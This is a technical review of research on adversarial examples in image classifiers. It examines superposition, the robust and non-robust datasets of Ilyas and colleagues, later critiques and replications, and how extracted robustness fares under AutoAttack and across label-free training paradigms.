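Allen-Zhu and Li also compared the weights of the image networks AlexNet and ResNet-34 before and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Most neurons kept weight vectors close to their original direction, while the ResNet-34's robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42% and its standard accuracy fell from above 80% to above 65%. This supports the idea that small changes to the weights can greatly affect robustness. But they started adversarial training from networks that had already had standard training, which makes similar weights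 more likely. Adversarial training usually starts from random weights, and when it does, they expect the network to avoid the mixtures from the beginning.

The two theories overlap. The dense direction in the dictionary data meets the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature, because it correlates with the label and a small perturbation can reverse that correlation. In the patch data, however, the designer gives each class a separate non-robust feature, while in the dictionary data the dense direction is a sum of patterns that are each robust on their own. Gradient descent adds a little of this direction to every neuron. Trained image models have a similar problem of entanglement.

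### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Here a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap.

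Features that overlap interfere with each other. In one example, a network stores five features in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so activating one feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, and the network can filter out small false readings. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their interference adds up on one target.

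Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in both directions. Their toy network compresses 100 input components into 20 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct the input. They trained 30 versions on data that varied in sparsity (the share of components that are zero). Sparser data led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, but vulnerability dipped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs.

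Next they trained the same networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, with an l2 budget equal to 10% of the input's length. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, different features interfered with each other about twice as much on average in the standard network as in the robust one. This experiment is more convincing than the first because it changes the training while keeping the data the same. But the robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition can't be the whole explanation.

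For real images, Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly. They fitted sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activity from a small number of directions, to ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with different l2 budgets. The activity of the more robust networks was easier to rebuild, which they attributed to less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training might make the activity vary along fewer dimensions, which could make it easier to rebuild regardless of how much the features overlap. They also had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed as a result.

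*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) isolates the effect of compression more cleanly in a later toy experiment. The network received evidence for several classes, and the label was the class with the most total evidence. An attack counted only if it left the true label unchanged. With as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack at any tested budget. Attacks succeeded when there were fewer dimensions than classes, and robust accuracy fell as compression increased.

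The fragility in this task comes from how the network stores its inputs, so the data need not contain any non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on what it overlaps with. Under the formal definition, by contrast, robustness depends only on the data and the attacker's budget. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. On CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions predicted the structure of attacks with a correlation of 0.89 when they squeezed the network's final representation into 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when they used 10 dimensions, one for each class.

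### Which features does adversarial training drop?

To explain why adversarial training reduces superposition, Elimadi proposes that the network discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. The test uses the same reconstruction task and network size as Gorton and Lewis, but multiplies the 30 "robust" components by 6.0 and the 70 "non-robust" ones by 0.2. A component counts as discarded if its weight vector is shorter than 0.01.

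At all four sparsity levels, from 78% to 90%, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 small components. At the two highest levels, the standard network dropped none of them. Adversarial training therefore contributed to the dropping, which wasn't caused by the components' small size alone.

The perfect match is less impressive given the sizes of the components. The large components are 30 times as big as the small ones, and the loss depends on squared error, so each large component matters about 900 times as much. All 70 small components together carry only about 0.26% of the squared signal, so dropping them barely increases the loss. The attacker's l2 budget is 10% of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 in these data, while a small component never exceeds 0.2. A gap this wide makes it easy for adversarial training to keep the large components and drop the small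 ones, and Elimadi acknowledges that the results can be sensitive to the ratio.

In a reconstruction task, the network has no label to predict, so a component can't be useful in the sense of the formal definition, and its size has to serve as a proxy for robustness. In the Tsipras toy model, a classifier loses accuracy when it drops the weak coordinates. Elimadi's network has no comparable tradeoff. Elimadi describes the setup as an approximation of the original idea.

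The data-generation code printed in the paper draws a new random split into 30 and 70 components every time it runs. If the training program called it for each batch, every component would be large in some batches and small in others, and there would be no fixed set of 70 to drop. The reported match makes sense only if the program generated the data once or reused the same split. Elimadi says the split was saved when the data were generated, which fits a single call, but the paper doesn't include the training program.

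The other problem is with the claim that the dropped features had more harmful interference. The printed formula, WWᵀ, gives a 20-by-20 matrix that compares hidden dimensions, but comparing the 100 features requires the 100-by-100 matrix WᵀW. This may be only a typo. Even with the right matrix, the analysis may be measuring the direction of leftover noise, because a dropped feature's weight vector has almost zero length and the description suggests that the analysis rescales every vector to length 1. Neither issue affects the count of dropped features, which uses the original lengths.

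Elimadi's first experiment, before the rescaling, makes the proposed explanation harder to accept in general. All 100 components had the same distribution, so none was more robust than any other. Adversarial training still dropped more of them than standard training did, which suggests that it can reduce the number of stored features even when all are equally robust.

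## How were robust features first extracted from natural images?

Nobody designs the features in photographs, so nobody could specify which ones are robust. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to identify them instead. They built a robust dataset, in which each training picture keeps, as far as possible, only what that network responds to. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was fairly robust, although it had never seen an attacked image. This seemed to show that robust features can be separated from the rest of a real picture.

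### The algorithm

The procedure starts with a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 against an l2 budget of 0.5. The last step inside the network is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it (the penultimate layer) for each class. The decision depends on the image only through those numbers, so Ilyas and colleagues count them as the features the network uses. Let g(x) be the list of these numbers for an image x. For each training image x with label y, the algorithm runs as follows:

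1. Draw another training image x′ at random, without looking at y.
2. Adjust the pixels of x′ by gradient descent to bring its penultimate-layer numbers as close as possible to those of x. In symbols, look for the image z that minimises ‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂, starting from z = x′.
3. Save the result with the label y.

Suppose x is a dog and x′ is a ship. The search starts from x′ and takes 1,000 steps of l2 length 0.1, constrained only to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Opposite corners of the space of CIFAR-10 images are only about 55 apart, so 1,000 steps are enough to remove every trace of the ship. The resulting picture is saved with the label "dog", and the adversarially trained network responds to it much as it did to the dog. In a second version, the search starts from random noise and takes 10,000 steps.

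The aim is a dataset in which every feature the network uses correlates with the label as it did in the original pictures, while every other feature has a correlation of zero. Matching the penultimate layer should achieve the first part, and the second depends on choosing the starting image at random. If that image is a ship, its textures are equally likely to end up under the label "dog" or "truck", so on average they carry no information about the label. This only works if the search doesn't change features it isn't optimising, such as these textures, which Ilyas and colleagues state as an assumption.

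The assumption can fail even in two dimensions. Suppose the network uses one feature, the first coordinate, which equals the label (+1 or −1) in the original data. Another feature, which the network ignores, is 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second coordinate. Matching the network's feature moves the starting point along the first coordinate only, but each unit of movement also shifts the ignored feature by 0.6. In the rebuilt data, the average product of the ignored feature and the label is therefore 0.6, when it should be zero. Only features at right angles to the ones the network uses are unchanged. Nobody has a list of the features in photographs that a network ignores, so Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee that those features were useless in the rebuilt data.

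### What a new network learned from the rebuilt pictures

Ilyas and colleagues tested every model on the original CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they also ran the algorithm with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
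| Adversarial training | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Standard training on robust dataset, built from images | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Standard training on robust dataset, built from noise | 84.10 | 48.27 | 29.40 |
| Standard training on control dataset, built from images | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Standard training on control dataset, built from noise | 45.60 | 1.50 | 0.0 |

At an attack budget of 0.25, a classifier trained on the robust dataset reaches a little under 60% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. At 0.5, it reaches about 30% of that network's robust accuracy if the search used to build the dataset starts from images, and about 40% if it starts from noise. The 30% figure corresponds to an accuracy of 21.85%, which is modest given that a classifier that answered "cat" to every picture would score 10% under any attack.

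The control datasets give almost no robustness, so the robustness must come from the adversarially trained network and not just from training on strange-looking rebuilt pictures. The control pictures also look different, because they tend to resemble the starting image more than the target. A picture labelled "dog" may still look like a ship, yet a network trained on such pictures classifies 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

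To check that their attack wasn't too weak, Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps, tried a different attack loss for 1,000 steps, and searched over step sizes. Accuracy never dropped by more than 2% and levelled off at 48.27% for both losses. That figure matches the accuracy on the noise-built dataset at a budget of 0.25, so the check apparently didn't cover the image-built dataset or the larger budget. Both attacks also rely on gradients. AutoAttack appeared only in 2020, and other researchers have since used it on robust datasets.

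Another worry was that the pictures might encode the weights of the original network. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks with other architectures on the same pictures and reported the same results. A network with a different architecture cannot reuse the original weights, so the pictures must pass on something more general.

To investigate the drop from 82.48% to about 48%, Ilyas and colleagues attacked the new network on three sets of images at a budget of 0.25. Its robust accuracy was 77.33% on the rebuilt pictures it had trained on, 62.49% on rebuilt versions of the test pictures, and 48.27% on the ordinary test pictures. They attribute the drop of about 15 points between the first two sets to imperfect generalisation from training pictures to new ones, and the further drop of about 14 points to the difference between rebuilt and ordinary pictures.

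This account seems reasonable but probably incomplete. The new network is less robust on its own training pictures than the adversarially trained network is on test pictures. If the rebuilt pictures contained only robust clues, we would expect the new network to be more robust than this. Some fragile clues may have survived the rebuilding, as in the two-dimensional example, or the new network may have developed weaknesses of its own.

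The robustness also seems to fade quickly at larger perturbation budgets. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity attacks. At 8/255, the adversarially trained model had a robust accuracy of 61.6%, and the model trained on the robust dataset had 2.0%. A standard model had a robust accuracy of between 0.7% and 3.7% across the budgets tested. This test is harsher than the original, since an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows much longer perturbations than an l2 budget of 0.5.

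### Learning from fragile features alone

Ilyas and colleagues also built datasets designed so that only non-robust features indicate the label. They used PGD to perturb each training image, by at most 0.5 in l2 norm, until a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class. They then replaced the true label with the target class. To a human, the images look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

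They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, a picture of a dog may get any label, so its visible content should not help a network predict the label. With fixed targets, each picture gets the label of the next class in the list, so every dog is labeled "frog" and every cat "deer". The visible content then predicts the label perfectly during training, but a network that relies on it will get real test pictures wrong.

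Networks trained on these pictures still did well on ordinary test images with their true labels. On CIFAR-10, random targets gave 63.3% accuracy and fixed targets 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, which combines some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine larger classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, so the results don't depend on quirks of the usual test pictures.

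The fixed-target result is more surprising, because a network trained on dogs labelled "frog" could easily have learned to call anything that looks like a dog a frog. But when Ilyas and colleagues tested the network, its predictions matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time. It had mostly learned to associate the label "frog" with the faint patterns PGD added to the dogs, which also occur in pictures of real frogs.

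Ilyas and colleagues think this explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target pictures. Adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures with higher test accuracy, as we would expect if these networks had learned similar fragile features.

The relabelled pictures are good evidence that useful, non-robust features exist in real images. They are much weaker evidence about robust features, because the experiment could have had the same result even if the rest of each picture contained nothing that a network could use robustly.

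### Leaks and bugs

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies from its authors. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments and that none of their attempts failed. Two commenters reimplemented the relabelling from scratch, but nobody did the same for the robust dataset. One commenter found that models trained on the images released by the original team were somewhat robust, which tests the training step but not the extraction.

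Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features may still become correlated with randomly chosen target labels. The feature in the earlier example, which equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, is robust at a budget of 0.1. Assigning labels at random reduces its correlation with the label to zero. But PGD then pushes each picture towards its new label and may move this feature by 0.1 in that direction, which gives it a correlation of about 0.1. The shift is tiny in each picture, but a network can learn from it because it is consistent.

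Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, whose robustness to l2 changes of 0.25 can be calculated directly. A linear model restricted to those features reached 23.5% test accuracy after training on the random-target pictures and 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-target pictures. Goh calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound on the leak, because more complicated robust features might leak more. Goh also compares it with a total accuracy of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The original CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, and the leak would account for a larger share of that.

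Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original team, agreed that the leak was a real concern and said it was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-target dataset. In that dataset, robust features point strongly to the wrong class, and a small perturbation can't reverse this. Goh found no sign of a leak in the fixed-target images and considered it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy. The 43.7% result is therefore safer to rely on.

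Nakkiran took the opposite approach and made adversarial examples that contain no useful features. Ordinary PGD might get a dog classified as a plane partly by making the picture bluer, which is a real clue because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task. Each step of the attack moved the picture towards the target class for the network under attack and towards the true class for the other ten. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, these examples fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained network predict the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

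Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of adversarial example. In the table below, the two rows with an l2 budget of 0.5 come from Ilyas and colleagues, and the others come from Nakkiran. A high score on the true labels means the network learned from the perturbations, and a high score on the shifted labels means it learned from the visible picture.

| How the perturbations were made | Accuracy on true labels (%) | Accuracy on shifted labels (%) |
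|---|---|---|
| PGD on a standard network, l2 0.5 | 43.7 | 16.2 |
| PGD on an adversarially trained network, l2 0.5 | 5.8 | 65.5 |
| PGD on a standard network, l2 2.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| PGD on a standard network, l-infinity 8/255 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack, l2 2.5 | 2.8 | 70.8 |
| Nakkiran's attack, l-infinity 8/255 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's examples learned almost nothing that helped them predict the true labels, so a perturbation can fool a network without containing any useful feature. In Nakkiran's terms, standard PGD finds features, but "bugs" are also abundant.

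A toy dataset of all-black and all-white images, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong, supports the same point. A simple linear rule can tell black from white under l-infinity attacks of up to 0.9. Yet a ResNet18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data. Nakkiran argues that the dataset has no non-robust features in any reasonable sense, and that the network's fragility comes from overfitting.

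Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features. Their thesis requires only that some do, because then fixing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable. They also welcomed the finding that a new network learns nothing from adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks, since it fits their explanation of transfer.

The reply is less convincing when Engstrom and colleagues say that networks trained on fixed-target pictures rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones. They cite their own result of 43.7% for non-robust features against 16.2% for robust ones, but Nakkiran repeated the experiment with l-infinity PGD and found the reverse, 23.7% against 40.4%. Non-robust features were still useful there, since 23.7% is well above chance, but whether a network relies on them more than on robust features seems to depend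 on the attack.

Training on the robust dataset might make a model free of bugs as well as reliant on robust features, and we can't separate these two effects using the robust accuracies from the original experiment.

### The relabelling test on medical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and ultrasound scans. The attack used 100 steps of PGD with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The results are balanced accuracies, which weight every class equally regardless of size.

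Networks trained on the relabelled pictures beat chance on all five datasets. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue slides, they reached 59.24% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, they reached 81.62%, where guessing would give 50%. An adversarially trained network scored 83.68% on the same X-rays, only about two points higher.

Ordinary training gave 88.55% accuracy on PathMNIST, and adversarial training gave 76.08%. On OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, the figures were 82.90% and 72.60%. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the adversarially trained networks scored between 57.45% and 73.85% across the five sets, while the other networks fell to almost zero. The adversarially trained networks also did better on artificially corrupted images from every set except the X-rays. On corrupted retinal scans, for example, they scored 60.90%, compared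 with 27.72% for ordinary training.

The medical replication extends the finding about fragile features well beyond everyday photographs, but it has no fixed-target version, so Goh's leak could account for some of the accuracy. It also didn't rebuild any images to isolate robust features. Its evidence about robust features comes from adversarially trained networks, on the assumption that these networks rely mainly on such features. The original extraction experiment was meant to support that assumption, so the medical results aren't separate evidence for it.

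### Isolating features or copying a network?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the relabelled pictures work by distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one. Wallace reasoned that because the perturbations were chosen using a trained network, the data contain information about that network.

Wallace showed that the perturbations aren't necessary. A ResNet-18 trained briefly on CIFAR-10 got 63.1% of test pictures right. Wallace used it to label the training pictures and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% on the real test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digits to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels then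 recognised 91.04% of real digits.

Engstrom and colleagues answered that a new network could not be copying the original's weights, because their results held across architectures. That leaves copying features, which they said was their hypothesis. If the original network's features were useless on new pictures, a copy would be too. A network that labels green pictures "frog", for example, passes on a useful feature, because frogs often appear against green. They also pointed to Nakkiran's examples, whose labels match the original network's outputs but don't let a new network recover what the original had learned.

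This reply works fairly well for non-robust features, because the copied features are tested on new, correctly labelled pictures. The robust dataset raises a harder problem, because the experiment, as Ilyas and colleagues themselves write, "can be seen as a form of distillation". The algorithm records how one network responds to each picture and builds a new picture that produces the same response. A new network trained on these pictures is robust if the original was and fragile otherwise, as we would expect from copying.

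A network can become robust by imitating a robust network, even on images that still contain non-robust features. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) trained new networks to imitate an adversarially trained ResNet18 on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, and they acquired most of its robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. Networks that imitated a standard network weren't robust. A robust imitator therefore isn't good evidence that its training images contain only robust features.

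The imitators in the distillation experiment learned from the original network's outputs during training. With the robust dataset, the new network trains on ordinary labels, without the original's outputs, so whatever makes it robust must come from the pixels. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to show that changing only the training pictures can make ordinary training produce a more robust network. Distillation doesn't undermine that result. The result means that standard training doesn't produce fragile networks on every dataset.

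But training pictures can make a model robust without isolating a feature of the original photographs. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) creates small sets of training pictures by matching the path that a network follows during adversarial training. Models trained on these pictures in the ordinary way become more robust. The method is designed to encode information about an adversarial training run in the pictures. Ilyas and colleagues say they weren't trying to encode any particular weights, and their results with other architectures support this. Still, a network trained on such pictures could be robust either because they isolate features of the original photographs or because they encode information about adversarial training.

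Changing the source network can test whether the algorithm isolated a fixed property of the photographs. If it did, the result shouldn't depend much on which robust network was used. Lee and Lee (2022), in *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training*, built robust datasets from two adversarially trained networks, one of which had also trained on pictures from another dataset. New networks were more robust when trained on the robust dataset from the network that had seen the extra pictures. Lee and Lee conclude that these pictures had helped the source network learn better robust features.

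That may be right, since a better network could find more of what the photographs contain. But if the pictures only copy what the network learned, a better network would also produce better pictures. At the least, it is misleading to call the contents of a robust dataset "the robust features of CIFAR-10", because they depend on the network used to build it. The new networks in the original experiment varied in architecture, but they all learned by supervised classification, as their source did. If the pictures do isolate robust features, an encoder that learns in some other way, for example by filling in hidden patches, should also be able to use them.

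## Did the extracted features survive stronger attacks and other training methods?

Ilyas and colleagues measured robustness in networks that were trained with labels and tested only with gradient-based attacks. Later researchers ran AutoAttack on networks trained on robust datasets, and also trained encoders on the same kind of pictures without labels. Most of the robustness disappeared, although the amount lost depends on the norm, the network and whether the training pictures were randomly cropped.

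### Building a robust dataset by optimisation

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, tried to build a robust dataset without copying an adversarially trained network. Their method, adv-KIP, treats the pixels of the training images as the quantities to optimise. This requires a way to calculate how a trained model's predictions depend on its training data, so they used kernel regression. Given training images X with labels Y, its prediction for a new image x is

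f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

The kernel K measures how similar two images are, and K(x, X) lists the similarity of x to every training image. The prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The formula gives it without a training loop, so we can compute how a prediction changes when one pixel of a training image changes. Tsilivis and colleagues chose kernels that describe the training of infinitely wide neural networks, hoping that the finished dataset would also work for ordinary networks.

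The algorithm starts with a sample of ordinary training images. In each round it draws a second sample, attacks it with PGD, and adjusts the pixels and labels of the first sample to lower the kernel model's loss on the attacked images. On MNIST, with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, a kernel model fitted to the original digits had 98.46% accuracy without an attack and 0.07% under attack. A kernel model fitted to the optimised digits, which still look much like the originals, had 97.67% accuracy without an attack and 42.94% under attack. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the better of two kernels reached 60.14% without an attack and 36.30% under attack.

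Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on the optimised CIFAR-10 images. For comparison, they trained the same networks on a robust dataset, which they made by applying Ilyas and colleagues' algorithm to a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against l-infinity attacks. The table gives their results, in percentages, for three of the four architectures at 8/255.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
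|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Optimised dataset | 72.10 | 67.03 | 0.00 |
| Small convolutional network | Robust dataset | 59.15 | 52.91 | 0.00 |
| Small convolutional network | Adversarial training | 58.07 | 31.49 | 26.18 |
| VGG11 | Optimised dataset | 74.88 | 53.18 | 0.27 |
| VGG11 | Robust dataset | 61.59 | 34.64 | 0.40 |
| VGG11 | Adversarial training | 69.69 | 24.88 | 24.09 |
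| ResNet20 | Optimised dataset | 81.53 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| ResNet20 | Robust dataset | 66.29 | 7.35 | 0.00 |
| ResNet20 | Adversarial training | 73.95 | 39.17 | 35.35 |

The small network trained on optimised images looks twice as robust as its adversarially trained counterpart under PGD, but it gets every image wrong under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained networks lose at most about 5 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, so the architectures are capable of some robustness. The networks trained on either dataset score below the 10% they would get under AutoAttack by always giving the same answer.

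### Why PGD missed the errors

Croce and Hein had already shown that PGD can stall on a very confident model because the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero. This gradient shrinks as the model gives less probability to the wrong classes. With two classes, if the right class's score is 5 higher, the wrong class gets a probability of about 0.7%. If the score is 110 higher, that probability is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

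Tsilivis and colleagues found signs of this in a small network trained on either dataset. During training, the loss and its gradient shrank towards zero on test images the network classified correctly and grew on those it misclassified. The network was extremely confident about nearly every test image, while an adversarially trained one was less confident than its accuracy warranted. On the optimised dataset, accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 passes through the data, when the training loss had already reached zero. After that point, further training mostly raises confidence, which is enough to stop PGD from making progress.

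Running AutoAttack's four attacks separately gives a more specific diagnosis. The test below used an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and the same small network, this time trained on the robust dataset that Ilyas and colleagues released.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 65.25 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 60.02 |
| PGD with a loss unaffected by rescaling the outputs | 0.00 |
| FAB | 0.00 |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 0.07 |

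The second version of PGD also follows gradients, and it finds an error on every image. So the network's gradients lead to adversarial examples, and overconfidence only keeps an attack that uses cross-entropy from finding them.

Overconfidence can't be the full explanation, because a ResNet20 trained on the same pictures scored only 0.19% under the cross-entropy attack, which exposed its weakness. Tsilivis and colleagues say they can't explain the ResNet's poor results.

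Their procedure may have worsened the illusion of robustness for the other networks. They trained for up to 2,000 passes and chose the learning rate and stopping point that gave the best accuracy under PGD. Overconfidence can inflate that accuracy, so this choice tends to favour overconfident models. They also rebuilt the optimised dataset using attacks with the scale-independent loss, but the small network still scored 64.88% under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

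The original result probably depends less on this effect. Ilyas and colleagues got the same accuracy with two attack losses at an l2 budget of 0.25. If vanishing cross-entropy gradients had been protecting the network, we would expect the two accuracies to differ.

### Comparing like with like

The robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255 is not directly comparable with the 21.85% in the original experiment, which used an l2 budget of 0.5 and so allowed only much shorter perturbations. A fairer comparison uses only robust datasets whose source network was adversarially trained against l2 attacks. The table below shows robust accuracies in percent for networks trained on such datasets with ordinary supervised training.

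| Study and set-up | Attack | l2 0.5 | l-infinity 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ResNet-50 | PGD | 21.85 | – |
| Li and colleagues, random flips and crops | AutoAttack | 19.49 | 12.37 |
| Li and colleagues, no augmentation | AutoAttack | 8.24 | 4.27 |
| Tsilivis and colleagues, VGG11, no augmentation | AutoAttack | 6.94 | 4.65 |
| Tsilivis and colleagues, ResNet20, no augmentation | AutoAttack | 0.19 | 0.05 |

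With flips and crops, the l2 result under the stronger AutoAttack is close to the original result, which was modest.

Augmentation means altering the training images at random each time the network sees them. Li and colleagues pointed out that Tsilivis and colleagues had left it out, contrary to usual practice, and measured its effect. Random cropping alone raised l2 robust accuracy from 8.24% to 18.83%. Adding flips brought it to 19.49%, and adding colour changes brought it to 20.76%. Accuracy on unmodified images rose much less, from 77.82% to 82.51%.

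All of these runs use the same training pictures, so more than half of the best robust accuracy depends on how the network is trained on them. Differences in training may also explain part of the gap between the two teams' results. Li and colleagues trained for only 50 passes, whereas Tsilivis and colleagues allowed up to 2,000, and Nakkiran had already shown with black-and-white images that a network can be robust early in training and fragile once it has overfitted.

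Results in the l-infinity norm are much worse. At 4/255, where a perturbation can have an l2 length of up to 0.87, the network's accuracy is 12.37% even with augmentation (14.35% under PGD), barely better than always giving the same answer. At 8/255, none of the four architectures that Tsilivis and colleagues tested on their l-infinity robust dataset had an accuracy above 0.40%. The algorithm therefore passes on some robustness to small l2 perturbations, but almost none to the l-infinity perturbations usual in robustness benchmarks.

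### Can other training methods use the rebuilt pictures?

If a robust dataset isolates something general about photographs, then an encoder that learns without labels should benefit from it too. Li and colleagues tested this with their four learning paradigms: supervised, contrastive, masked-image and diffusion. Besides robustness, they measured usefulness, which is accuracy without an attack. For a filter g and a paradigm T, they write usefulness as U(g, T) and robustness as R(g, T), and take the worst case of each:

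cross-paradigm usefulness = min over T of U(g, T)

cross-paradigm robustness = min over T of R(g, T)

(The printed formula for R has a slip. It lets the attacker choose the perturbation that most favours the model, although the experiments use a real attack.)

Some paradigms are less accurate than others even on unfiltered images, so Li and colleagues also define relative usefulness, which divides U(g, T) by the same paradigm's accuracy on those images. A score of 1 means that filtering did not reduce accuracy. The worst cases over the four paradigms were:

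| Images | Robust dataset | Non-robust dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.672 | 0.134 |

The last figure can't be a minimum, because the paper reports a lower value, 0.074, for contrastive learning on the same dataset. Correcting it would make the difference between the two datasets larger.

The robust pictures therefore keep much of what an encoder needs to recognise objects, even when the encoder learns without labels. This is good evidence that the pictures contain more than patterns useful to another supervised network. It also fits the fact that people can usually recognise the object in them.

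Li and colleagues conclude from the other column that non-robust features aren't "real" features but shortcuts that work within a single paradigm. The main experiment supports this less strongly than it seems to. They made each non-robust picture by changing a randomly chosen photograph by at most 0.5 in l2 norm, so a picture labelled "dog" may show a ship with a faint dog-like pattern on top. A supervised network is trained on the labels, so it learns to use the pattern. An encoder trained without labels will probably represent the ship instead, and the linear classifier added later has to predict "dog" from that representation. The scores could therefore be low even if the faint patterns predicted the labels very well.

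A second experiment removes this problem by starting the search from random noise, so no visible object competes with the pattern. Li and colleagues took non-robust features from each of the three label-free paradigms and tested them on all four paradigms. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, where guessing would score 10%.

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
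|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71 | 60.02 | 10.09 | 13.66 |
| Masked-image | 12.02 | 21.65 | 22.19 | 15.47 |
| Diffusion | 14.07 | 14.11 | 18.07 | 31.08 |

The contrastive row strongly supports their conclusion. A supervised network had the labels and no competing features, but it could hardly use the features that gave contrastive learning 60%. The masked-image row fits less well, because those features were almost as useful to contrastive learning as to masked-image modelling, and not very useful to either.

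Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training paradigms. At an l-infinity budget of 4/255, they fooled different architectures trained with labels but seldom fooled encoders trained in another way, even with the same architecture. The choice of attack explains some of this poor transfer. Perturbations made with the full contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simpler attack, which pushes an image's representation away from its starting point, lowered it to 33.20%, and an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between paradigms isn't absolute.

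### Useful pictures, fragile encoders

To test robustness, Li and colleagues built two robust versions of CIFAR-10, one from a supervised network and one from a contrastive network, both adversarially trained against l-infinity attacks. They then trained new encoders on these datasets in the standard way and attacked the encoders with AutoAttack at 4/255. The figures are percentages.

| Training pictures | Supervised encoder | Worst of the four paradigms |
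|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Robust dataset from the supervised source | 3.52 | 0.23 |
| Robust dataset from the contrastive source | 2.21 | 1.16 |

All of these scores are far below the 10% that a model would get by always giving the same answer. Encoders trained on the rebuilt pictures can recognise objects, but not under attack. Li and colleagues conclude that robust features aren't enough to make models robust without a method such as adversarial training.

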